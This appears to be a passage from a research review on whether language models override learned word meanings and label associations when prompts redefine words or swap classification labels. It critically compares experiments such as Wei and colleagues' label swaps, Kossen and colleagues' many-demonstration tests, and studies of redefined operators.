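An interference of 1.16 divides the odds of the new answer by about 3, and one of 3.97 divides them by about 53. The *jaguar* items are a little surprising because the animal meaning still interferes, even though most models presumably already know that a Jaguar is a car and the definition only has to select that meaning.

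Wang measured association strength by leaving out the new definition, asking for a word related to *doctor*, and computing log P(*hospital*) − log P(*forest*). Outside the antonym family, a stronger preference for the word associated with the old meaning correlated with more interference, after controls for word frequency, wording, model size and several other factors.

The rise is well short of one for one, however. If a model simply combined its old preference with the evidence from the definition, as in the formula for posterior odds, the two would add on a logarithmic scale, and each extra unit of old preference would reduce the margin by about one unit. The measured reduction was 0.2 units at most. A definition therefore seems to suppress most of the old preference instead of just outweighing it. If the measured preferences are very noisy, though, noise may explain part of the result,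 since it also flattens a slope of this kind.

The older paper *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) appears to conflict with this finding. It reports that models with stronger world knowledge were better at setting that knowledge aside when a prompt described a hypothetical situation, although most of them seemed to rely on simple word cues. Both findings can be true, since a model that knows more may be better at overriding associations in general, even if its strongest ones remain the hardest to override.

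The antonym result is hard to interpret because antonym items ask for "a synonym of" the defined word, while all the others ask for "a word related to" it. If *small* means *big*, then *big* is an exact synonym of *small*. If *doctor* means *forest*, a careful reader might offer *tree* as a related word, but the question rules out *hospital* less clearly. The synonym wording could therefore reduce interference whatever words are used. Wang acknowledges this and suggests varying the question while keeping the redefinitions the same.

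Opposites also have an advantage because they often appear together in ordinary text, as *small* and *big* do but *doctor* and *forest* do not. When the prompt defines *small* as *big*, the model's training partly supports the new answer, while a neutral word such as *class* gets no such support. This support could even push interference below zero, and interference for antonyms was −0.63 in Gemma-2-9B Instruct. The low average for antonyms is therefore weak evidence that models readily give up the meaning of *small*.

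### Restoring the lost margin

Wang also used activation patching to test which internal states could restore the margin. In this method, the experimenter saves the numbers a model computes at certain words in one prompt and writes them over the corresponding numbers while the model processes another prompt. Wang saved numbers from the neutral prompt and wrote them into the prompt with the familiar word. The tests covered five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used, for each model, only the antonym items on which it had shown interference. This made 142 combinations of item and model.

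Wang used a prompt that defines *small* as *big* and then asks for a synonym of *small*, and replaced the model's activations at three places: *small* in the definition, *big* in the definition, and *small* in the question. A recovery of 1 means the margin returned to its neutral level, and 0 means it did not change. Replacing the activations at all three places gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06, depending on the model. Replacing them only at the two occurrences of *small*, at the same layer, gave 0.59 to 0.89. The prompts differ only at those two occurrences, so overwriting the activations there early in the network is close to swapping the word itself.

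*Big* is more interesting because it is the same word in both prompts. Wang kept the correct numbers at both occurrences of *small* but took the numbers at *big* from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was negative in every model.

In Gemma-2-2B, patching in the wrong numbers at *big* didn't help because it lowered the raw score of the new answer more than that of the old associate. The new answer's score fell by 8.04 and the old associate's by 6.02, so the margin shrank by 2.02. The correct patch left the new answer's score almost unchanged (+0.17) and lowered the old associate's by 3.72, so the margin grew by 3.89.

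Part of this may be trivial, because the other item usually has a different new meaning and the swap may just have erased *big* from the definition. Wang notes that a fairer test would take the numbers from another item with the same new meaning. The patching also can't explain why association strength matters, since it used the one family in which strength made no clear difference.

### Capitals that the model must recall and reassign

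In Wang's prompts, the definition always contains the new answer, so a model can answer by finding *doctor* and copying the word paired with it, without recalling any learned association. It can also copy the answer from the prompts that give Poland a false capital.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) devised a task in which copying from the prompt gives the wrong answer. In the prompt, Canada and Germany hypothetically switch capitals, and Berlin is given as the capital of Canada. The model must then name the capital of Germany, which would be Ottawa.

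The model has to recognize that Germany now gets the capital Canada had. The prompt never mentions Ottawa, so to assign it to Germany, the model has to use the Canada–Ottawa association it learned in training while setting aside the Germany–Berlin one. It would fail if it ignored all its learned associations about capitals or if it followed all of them.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) combines the same two demands in questions that link two facts. For example, if the Louvre were in Rome, a model asked which country the museum is in would have to set aside the fact that it is in Paris but still recall that Rome is in Italy.

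Success on the swapped-capitals task is informative, but the most likely wrong answer, *Berlin*, is ambiguous. Berlin is the real capital of Germany and also appears in the prompt, so a model that answers *Berlin* may be recalling the fact or copying the word. Leaving out the clause about Canada's new capital would prevent this copying but make the rule slightly less explicit.

Niu and colleagues ran the task on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used 1,000 prompts and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's most probable next token. They plotted the results as a smoothed curve and gave no accuracy figures in the text, so it is hard to tell how accurate even the largest model was.

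The models learned to copy a repeated sequence of random words abruptly, between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. They learned to handle swapped capitals much later, and their accuracy on that task fluctuated more from one saved copy to the next than their accuracy on word translation. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recalling facts and overriding them at the same time.

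They conclude that the more complex forms of in-context learning develop gradually and predictably as models grow. This is reasonable for translation, where they fit a formula relating accuracy to model size. They didn't fit one for swapped capitals, and that curve fluctuates too much to be good evidence of predictability.

Higher accuracy in larger or later models could also come from better recall alone. A model that hasn't learned that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can't answer "Ottawa" for Germany when the two countries' capitals are swapped, however good it is at overriding learned associations. An experimenter could control for this by first asking each model for the real capitals, then scoring only the pairs for which it gets both right.

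### Redefined operators and logic gates

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow stated rules in problems that require some calculation. They wrote 30 short problems on Boolean algebra and digital circuits and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which had no access to tools. Some problems redefine an operator or a gate. Others lack information, contain contradictions or are easy to misread, and the right response to these is often to point out the difficulty.

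On the redefinitions, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini 71.4%. These percentages correspond to six, six and five correct answers out of seven.

In one problem, the prompt redefines AB, which normally means "A and B", as A + B, which means "A or B". The model must then simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". The answer would normally be B, but the new definition turns the expression into (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, using the usual meaning of AB instead of the one in the prompt.

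A second problem describes a NAND gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the description and used the standard NAND truth table. Thota and colleagues count this as an error if the marking scheme requires models to follow the prompt. As in the Poland and London example, a model that treats the description as a mistake has some reason to correct it.

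With seven problems, one answer changes a model's score by 14 percentage points, so the difference between Gemini and the other two means little. The figures Thota and colleagues report don't support their statement that redefinitions had the lowest accuracy of the five categories in all three models. For Claude and Gemini, redefinitions tie with underspecified problems, and ChatGPT did slightly worse on ambiguous hardware questions (83.3%). The category scores for Claude and ChatGPT each add up to 28 correct answers out of 30, or 93%, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 90% for both. The study shows that capable models sometimes ignore a stated definition, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

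### A rule in words and a rule in examples

Stating the new rule in the prompt lets an experiment measure how much a learned association lowers a model's performance once it has the new mapping, but not whether the model would have found the mapping by itself. Most stated rules are also narrower than the rules in demonstrations. Learning that *doctor* means *forest* doesn't help a model work out what *nurse* means, whereas a model that has inferred the rule behind *hot → dloc* (the opposite, spelled backwards) should be able to apply it to any word with an opposite.

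In another experiment, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote questions whose answers depend on what the words mean there. Without definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. Adding a short definition cut its overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%, although some definitions shared words with the correct option, which made it easier to spot.

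Some of the errors the model made without definitions may have been unavoidable, because the way a word is used doesn't always reveal what it means. But that is also true of invented words, and the model did much better on those, which have no earlier meaning to confuse with the new one.

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) directly compared a stated rule with an example, using 870 ordered word pairs and one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In their illustration, the prompt tells the model to interpret *letter* as *mouse*, and the model then completes a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. On average across all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word (here *letter*) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word (*mouse*) from 18% to 2%.

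An example without the instruction had almost no such effect. After a sentence in which a letter eats crumbs, the model was no more likely to write *letter* for *mouse*. But when one ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs followed the redefinition, the model was again more likely to write *mouse* than *letter*.

It's debatable whether this counts as failing to follow the instruction. The instruction concerns how to read *letter*, but the test measures which word the model writes, so a model could follow the instruction exactly and still write *mouse*. A single sentence also gives the model much less evidence than a list of demonstrations that all follow the same rule.

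## Classification labels swapped in the examples

Classification experiments give a model much stronger evidence for a new rule than one sentence in which a letter eats crumbs. Some show it dozens of labeled texts that all follow the same altered mapping. Their results seem to conflict. One study found that large models reverse most of their answers, another that models of up to 12 billion parameters never override a label, and a third that models with about 1 billion parameters learn swapped labels. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured success.

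### Random labels

Min and colleagues started the dispute in 2022, when they found that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy. Task recognition, as Pan and colleagues defined it in 2023, would explain this result because it doesn't depend on which label is paired with which text.

However, a model that does use the pairing could produce the same result. In a balanced two-class task, random drawing leaves about half of the labels correct. These support the usual mapping about as strongly as the wrong labels count against it, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. Swapping every label is a better test because all the demonstrations then support the reversed mapping.

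Random labels also do more harm than the 2022 result suggests. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* covers seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 16 classification datasets. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.6% with correct labels and 38.3% with random labels, compared with 33.8% with no demonstrations. These scores are macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "hate speech" answers that were right) with recall (the share of the hate speech it found), then averages over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

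When a task has more classes, fewer randomly assigned labels are correct. In a task with four animals as labels, Liu found accuracies of 78–92% with balanced, correct labels and 45–73% with random ones.

### The swap experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues swapped labels in six two-class tasks. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, and decided whether a sentence was subjective, whether two questions were duplicates, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a comment was hate speech. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, 16 per class, and each task had 100 test items. They raised the share of swapped labels from 0% to 100% but always scored answers against the original labels, so a score well below 50% indicates that the examples overrode the model's learned associations.

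In one large OpenAI model, average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Wei and colleagues report this drop for text-davinci-002, but Wei and Zhou report it for code-davinci-002 in Google's blog post. Each was the largest model tested in its family, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion about large models.

If a model with an accuracy of 90.3% flipped every answer, it would score 9.7%. This one therefore covered 67.8 of a possible 80.6 percentage points, or 84% of the distance. The same calculation works for any two-class task in which the model always gives one of the two labels:

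progress towards a full flip = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with swapped labels) / (2 × accuracy with correct labels − 100%)

A model that ignores the swap scores 0% on this scale, and one that flips every answer scores 100%. A model that guesses scores 50%, so results near the middle are ambiguous.

With all labels swapped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of the smaller models in the study barely changed and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override learned associations emerges as models grow.

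### How much of the difference is size

PaLM is the best evidence for an effect of size, because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data and procedure. The OpenAI comparison is weaker, partly because OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance, so Wei and colleagues count it among the "small" models. This makes the argument partly circular, because they are using a model's behavior to decide whether it is large.

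Differences in ordinary ability also affect the comparison. Even with correct labels, the largest GPT-3 model scored at about chance on detecting duplicate questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. A model that performs at chance on some tasks will get about 50% on them whatever the demonstrations show, so its average across all tasks can't fall far below chance, even if it follows the swapped labels perfectly on the tasks it can do.

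The task with the labels "subjective" and "objective" doesn't fit the pattern, because accuracy dropped in every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues have no explanation. Perhaps the small models had only a weak association between these words and the sentences they describe, so there was little to override.

### Learning a mapping without having to override one

Small models might fail at swapped labels because they can't learn a mapping from demonstrations, or because they can learn one but can't override the old one. Wei and colleagues separated these possibilities by using *foo* and *bar* as labels. On film reviews, the mid-sized text-curie-001 followed the demonstrations 74 percentage points more often with *foo* and *bar* than with swapped labels. It could evidently learn the mapping, but the ordinary meanings of the label words interfered when the labels were swapped.

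The smallest models often struggled with unrelated labels too, though the size needed depended on the task. When PaLM had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance and the one with 540 billion was well above it. On hate speech, accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion. Code-davinci-002 did about equally well whether the labels were numbers, letters or names of fruit.

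Models still rely heavily on learned associations in these tests, because they have to understand the inputs before they can group them. Wei and colleagues checked this by replacing words in the inputs with other words from the same prompt. When they replaced every word, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all tasks.

Another test used inputs that didn't involve word meanings. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers, and the labels depended on whether a weighted sum of the numbers exceeded a hidden threshold. Code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 percentage points and the smaller Codex models by at most 9. Among the PaLM models, though, size made little difference on tasks of this kind, so larger models aren't always better at learning a mapping from scratch.

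Instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as requests with answers in ordinary language, made models better at learning unrelated labels but worse at following swapped ones. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better at learning unrelated labels by 9.6 percentage points at the 8-billion-parameter size. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance when all the labels were swapped, probably because instruction tuning repeatedly trains a model to use words such as "positive" in their usual sense.

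### The override rate of exactly zero

Krishna Kumar reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in November 2025, after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. The abstract describes the semantic override rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, but the paper's formula always gives zero because it counts only answers that match both the original and the swapped label.

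The paper's other figures are more useful. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 Instruct with eight demonstrations. The last column uses the formula above and applies only to two-class tasks.

| Task (dataset) | Classes | Accuracy with correct labels | Swapped: matches original label | Swapped: matches altered label | Progress towards a full flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
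| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 53% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 52% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 64.6% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 68% |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 2 | 66.8% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 39% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2 | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% | 12% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 3 | 74.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% | – |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 3 | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% | – |
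| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | – |

Swapping the labels in the demonstrations lowered the model's accuracy on film reviews by about 45 percentage points, measured against the original labels. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that label meanings are rigid. Still, the model didn't learn to reverse its answers reliably. By the measure used for the 2023 results, it went about half of the way to a full flip, compared with 84% of the way for OpenAI's large model.

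A model might score near 50% because it guesses, because it reverses nearly all its answers in some prompts and almost none in others, or because it favors the last label in the prompt, which is right half the time if the classes are balanced. The order of the demonstrations can matter a lot. Liu took eight demonstrations that all had the wrong label for the query and corrected one of them. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% when the corrected one came just before the query, but stayed at 0% when it came first.

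The prompts also made it harder for the examples to override learned associations than in the 2023 experiments. Krishna Kumar's prompts begin with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, and the demonstrations then contradict it, so a model that calls a good review POS is following the instruction. Wei and colleagues used the headings "Input" and "Output" and at least four times as many demonstrations. They found that headings such as "Review" and "Sentiment" made the smallest Codex model worse at learning unrelated labels, so wording that names the task can strengthen the learned association.

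Another problem with the four-class task is that Krishna Kumar sampled the demonstrations at random, so a prompt may include none from the query's class and therefore not show which new label that class should get. With eight demonstrations and four equally common classes, the chance of this is (3/4)⁸, or about 10%.

On the duplicate-question task, accuracy rose from 40.6% without demonstrations to 71.6% with swapped demonstrations. This is surprising because the low accuracy without demonstrations might suggest a weak association that is easy to override. The swapped demonstrations seem to have helped the model recognize the task, after which it used the labels in their ordinary sense. This also makes weak associations a less convincing explanation for the 2023 subjectivity result.

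### Learning swapped labels at 1 billion parameters

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, from October 2025, reports that all seven of its small models learned swapped labels. The models included transformers, state-space models (which process text through a running internal summary), and combinations of the two designs. The experiment scored answers against the swapped labels and measured improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations.

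With 32 demonstrations, macro-F1 rose from 34–38% to 41–47%, a modest gain of between 5 and 10 percentage points for each model. Guessing would score 50% on a balanced two-class task.

A bigger problem is that six of the seven models scored higher against the swapped labels than against the correct ones before seeing any demonstrations. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 38.5% against the swapped labels and 27.7% against the correct ones. It therefore had no useful association for the demonstrations to override, at least on average across the 16 datasets.

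Unequal class sizes could produce this odd pattern. Suppose 20% of the comments in a dataset are hate speech and a model answers "hate" every time. Its macro-F1 is about 17%. If the experimenter swaps the two labels in the answer key, the score rises to about 44%, although the model's answers haven't changed. Demonstrations could then improve the score just by showing which label is more common, even if the model learns nothing about which texts get that label.

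The results with 32 demonstrations are similar. Six of the seven models scored higher with swapped labels than with correct ones, the opposite of what we'd expect if learned associations were interfering. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the highest score with correct labels (49.3%, against 44.8% with swapped ones). It is the only model that seems to have had much of an association to override at 32 demonstrations.

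The table compares the three experiments.

| | Wei and colleagues | Krishna Kumar | *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five families, up to 540 billion parameters | Eight models, 1–12 billion | Seven models, 1–1.5 billion |
| Swapped tasks | Six, all two-class | Eight, with two to four classes | 16, some with more than two classes |
| Demonstrations | 32 | 1 to 8 | 4 to 32 |
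| How the model answers | Writes a label | Writes up to three tokens; unusable answers don't count | Most probable first token among the options |
| Main measure | Accuracy against the original labels | Answers matching both labels at once | Gain in macro-F1 against the swapped labels |
| Reported result | Large models override | No override | All models learn the swap |

The main results of the two 2025 studies can't show whether small models override learned associations, because one measure could only give zero and the other could rise without any override. The film-review figures are better evidence, and they suggest that a model with 8 billion parameters partly overrides its learned associations.

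### When meaning and demonstrations pull equally hard

A more recent experiment helps explain scores near the middle. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using base versions without instruction tuning. They gave each model the same prompts with ordinary labels and with swapped labels. Each prompt had 12 examples, six per class, on distinctions such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish.

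Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. With ordinary labels, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favor the same answer. With swapped labels, they favor opposite answers. This makes it possible to calculate how much each contributes:

part that follows the demonstrations = (ordinary margin + swapped margin) / 2

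part that follows word meaning = (ordinary margin − swapped margin) / 2

In Qwen3-4B, the margin with ordinary labels was 5.4, of which 2.86 followed the demonstrations and about 2.5 reflected word meaning. With swapped labels, the two parts oppose each other, leaving a margin of only about 0.3. The model therefore favored the demonstrated label by more than 200 to 1 with ordinary labels and by roughly 1.4 to 1 with swapped ones. The two parts were similarly balanced in the other two models.

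An accuracy near 50% can therefore occur when the demonstrations have a large effect that word meaning almost exactly offsets. It needn't mean that the demonstrations have confused the model or that the model has ignored them. When the two effects are this closely balanced, a slightly stronger association or a few more demonstrations could change many answers at once, which may be one reason studies of similar models reach such different conclusions.

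More demonstrations can move a model's predictions toward the swapped labels, although Kossen and colleagues concluded that they can't fully overcome what the model learned about the labels in training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt swapped labels for financial sentiment than to adopt a persona.

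### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, can succeed where demonstrations alone fail. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues showed this in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) with a task called Navigate. Each question lists a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the swapped version, the model must answer "No" when they do and "Yes" when they don't.

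Bornschein and colleagues compared three ways of using the same examples with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2: putting them in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on them one at a time, and fine-tuning it on whole prompts that contained several demonstrations. Prompting alone did very badly when the labels were swapped. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially the one that included demonstrations.

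With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning appeared to do better because the model was still close to guessing. The methods that used demonstrations could already solve the navigation problem, so they gave the usual answer, which was now wrong. In a five-class version about geometric shapes, all the methods started out below chance for the same reason. A below-chance score on the altered labels is therefore evidence that a model can do the original task but hasn't yet learned the new labels.

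The comparison isn't entirely even, since fine-tuning can repeat each example up to 15 times while a prompt usually shows it once. Still, the result counts against a simple rule that larger models override learned associations and smaller ones don't. Gemma-2 27B is larger than any of Krishna Kumar's models but did poorly with only the prompt.

Bornschein and colleagues also found that both kinds of fine-tuning improved significantly when they told the model that all the answers were flipped. The difficulty therefore included working out that the labels were swapped, as well as applying the swap.

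Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a forerunner of this approach. It fine-tunes a model on many tasks in which arbitrary symbols replace the meaningful labels, so the model has to learn from the demonstrations in each prompt. The model then uses this skill on new tasks without further changes to its weights. Bornschein and colleagues instead fine-tune separately for each task. They cite an average accuracy of 84.4% for symbol tuning on 11 language tasks, compared with 82.2% for ordinary prompting of the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. Their own method got the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to 84.3%.

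Fine-tuning can also make learned associations harder to override. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three collections of political texts with their correct labels. They then gave the models a codebook, a list of labels and definitions, in which every definition had moved to a different label. Fine-tuning made the models 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to use the original labels in all six combinations of model and collection. It didn't reliably make them better at following the new definitions.

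The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on what the labels mean during training. Training on swapped labels teaches the model the swap, training on arbitrary symbols teaches it to work out the labels' meanings from the prompt, and training on ordinary labels tends to strengthen the associations that swapped examples have to override. Flan-PaLM's behavior fits this pattern.

### Copying labels from similar texts

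Mishra and colleagues also tested demonstrations, and with them Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, followed a complete reassignment of labels. Their datasets cover protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan, and party manifestos, with between 5 and 49 labels. Without demonstrations, the model followed the reassigned definitions only 3–13% of the time and kept to the original labels 21–56% of the time.

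They then added 8 to 20 demonstrations, choosing the training texts most similar to the query. When the definitions were reassigned to different labels but the demonstrations kept their original labels, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new mapping was only about 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When the demonstrations also used the new mapping, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. It had scored 0.55 to 0.77 with the original definitions and labels, so changing every label lowered its scores surprisingly little.

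Mistral-7B could have got most of the swapped labels right by copying the most common label among the demonstrations, so this result doesn't prove that it worked out the usual label and then replaced it. Similar texts tend to belong to the same class, and the most common label among the chosen demonstrations accounted for 53–76% of them on average. On two of the collections, under the original labels, a simple program that outputs the most common label without a language model achieved 74–93% of the improvement that demonstrations had brought.

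An experiment on override would be better if it chose demonstrations at random or included texts that resemble the query but belong to the other class. A model that copies labels from similar texts would then make mistakes that a model that applies the general rule would avoid.

The largest recent model in these experiments, Llama-3.3-70B from 2024, also followed relabeled demonstrations. There appears to be no published test of swapped labels on the frontier models of 2026. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on redefined words suggests that it could apply a swap stated in the prompt, but does not show whether it would infer one from demonstrations. It might also treat the swapped labels as mistakes and deliberately give the ordinary answer. Running the test with and without a sentence confirming the swap would help distinguish that choice from a failure to override learned associations.

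### Why two labels are easier than a world of capitals

A two-class swap is about the simplest new mapping possible. Both labels appear in a balanced prompt, and ruling out the usual one leaves only the other. With three labels, there are two ways to give every class a new label, and with four there are nine. An arbitrary reassignment of capitals has far more possibilities, and examples about France and Japan don't reveal which capital Germany now has.

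In an ordinary capitals prompt, the model also can't copy the answer from a similar demonstration. A film review resembles other reviews with the same label, but no other country shares Germany's capital, so the right answer is missing from the demonstrations and has to come from the weights.

Liu's experiments suggest that models are less likely to choose a classification label that is missing from the demonstrations. In the task with four animals, leaving out *dog* cut its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4. Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers. That can't be true in general, because models could then never name a capital that wasn't in the prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, the seven small models scored 60–73% on 17 recall tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translations, when given 16 correct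 demonstrations. The models must have recognized the kind of answer required, such as a capital city, and not just the particular words in the prompt.

Wrong answers also have a different effect on recall tasks. The table gives macro-F1 for Llama-3.2-1B with 16 demonstrations, except in the first row.

| Demonstrations | Classification | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| All correct | 38.1% | 69.6% |
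| Half correct | 33.1% | 64.0% |
| Random or shuffled answers | 30.8% | 14.7% |

Shuffling the answers lowered the model's classification score by a few points but cut its recall score by more than three-quarters, to well below its score with no demonstrations. This is partly because shuffling leaves more answers correct in classification. About half of the labels in a two-class task are still right afterwards, while almost none are if the answers are all different capitals. When half of the answers in the recall tasks were correct, Llama-3.2-1B did nearly as well as when all of them were.

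The recall result also limits how far the finding from 2022 applies. Shuffling keeps the same countries and capitals in the prompt and changes only their pairing. A model that relied purely on task recognition would still answer *Berlin* for Germany. The collapse shows that the pairing matters a great deal on these tasks, even for a model with about 1 billion parameters. Some of the 17 tasks, such as capitalizing a word, make a wrong pairing especially obvious, so the average may overstate the effect for capital cities and antonyms.

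The study tested swapped labels only on classification. Navigate with swapped labels is closer to the letter-reversal experiment than film reviews with swapped labels are, because the model has to work out an answer and then change it. But "Yes" and "No" both appear as options in every Navigate question, so the model only has to choose the other word. To get from *big* to *llams*, the model has to recall a word that isn't in the prompt and then spell out a string it has probably never seen.

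## How the number of examples changes the outcome

Most experiments on swapped labels used between one and 32 demonstrations, so some of the differences in their results could come from the number of demonstrations alone. If every demonstration adds a little evidence for the new mapping, a model that still uses the old labels after eight reviews might stop using them after 80.

Papers often call the effect of adding demonstrations an effect of "context length", a term that can mean the number of demonstrations, the number of tokens in the prompt, or the number of tokens between a piece of evidence and the query. Adding a demonstration increases the first two and moves earlier demonstrations further from the query, but the three quantities don't always change together. Kossen and colleagues could fit 140 short film reviews into LLaMA-2's limit of 4,096 tokens, but only 28 pairs of passages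 for a task about whether one passage follows from the other. The two prompts are about equally long, but the first contains five times as many demonstrations. An experimenter can also add filler text, which changes the length and the distance but not the number of demonstrations, or reorder the demonstrations, which changes only their distance from the query.

### A score after every demonstration

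In 2023, Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. Earlier studies had usually tried only a few numbers of demonstrations, but Kossen and colleagues tested every number from zero up to the token limit. This took no extra computation, because a language model processing a prompt computes a prediction for every token in it. In a prompt with 140 labeled reviews, the prediction at the tenth label therefore tests the model with nine demonstrations, and the prediction at the last label tests it with 139.

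Besides accuracy and log-likelihood, Kossen and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. Entropy is zero when one label gets all the probability, and with two labels it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when each gets half.

The choice of measure matters most for random labels. With the maximum number of film reviews in the prompt, random labels lowered accuracy by only 6.8 percentage points for Falcon-7B and 3.6 for its instruction-tuned version, but by 34.8 for LLaMA-2 70B. LLaMA-2 70B's average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so it typically gave the correct label 1.7 times as much probability when the demonstrations were correct as when their labels were random. It did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

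Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why Min and colleagues found so little effect in 2022. The earlier study measured accuracy rather than probabilities, always used 16 demonstrations, included only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and may have used some tasks on which the models were close to guessing. The fixed number of demonstrations seems especially important, because random labels can help before they do harm. In the small Falcon models, log-likelihood sometimes improved with random labels, presumably because the demonstrations still showed the task and the format. A model needs more demonstrations to learn that the labels are noise, so a small drop in performance at 16 demonstrations does not reliably predict the drop at 60.

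### Who wrote this message?

Random labels can show whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but not whether it can learn a mapping that never appeared in its training. To test whether models can learn such a mapping, Kossen and colleagues took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace messaging service. They removed 42 that were links, article summaries, missed-call notices or meeting notes, and asked the models who wrote each remaining message. One author had written 58 and the other 51, so always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. Many of the messages, such as "No problem!" and "The vacation is 16 days!", contain few clues to who wrote them.

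Every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size and with more examples. The models may have used subject matter as well as writing style, since several messages could concern the same meeting. Either way, they can't have learned from their training who wrote these private messages, so they must have learned it from the prompt.

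The models' training also gave them no reason to favor the wrong author, so the task resembles labeling reviews *foo* and *bar*, where a model has to learn a new mapping without overriding an old one.

### Swapped labels level off

Kossen and colleagues then swapped the labels. In tasks with more than two classes, they rotated the labels, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. The models learned the new labels well enough to do better than chance, so the demonstrations changed many of their answers. But the models stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this difference stopped shrinking as the number of demonstrations grew.

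The table shows how much higher entropy was with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, at the maximum number of demonstrations.

| Task | Labels | Maximum demonstrations | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 140 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Subjectivity | 2 | 79 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 76 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
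| News topics | 4 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Because entropy can't fall below zero with ordinary labels, the difference on news means that LLaMA-2 70B's entropy averaged at least 1.00 with rotated labels. The maximum with four labels is 1.39, so this average is closer to an even spread over the four topics than to certainty. Model size has no consistent effect, since the difference shrinks in larger models on film reviews but grows on hate speech.

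The small differences on subjectivity fit the idea that models have only a weak association to override on that task. Even the small models tested by Wei and colleagues followed swapped labels there. But entropy measures confidence, not correctness, so a model that gave the wrong labels with equal confidence would also show no difference.

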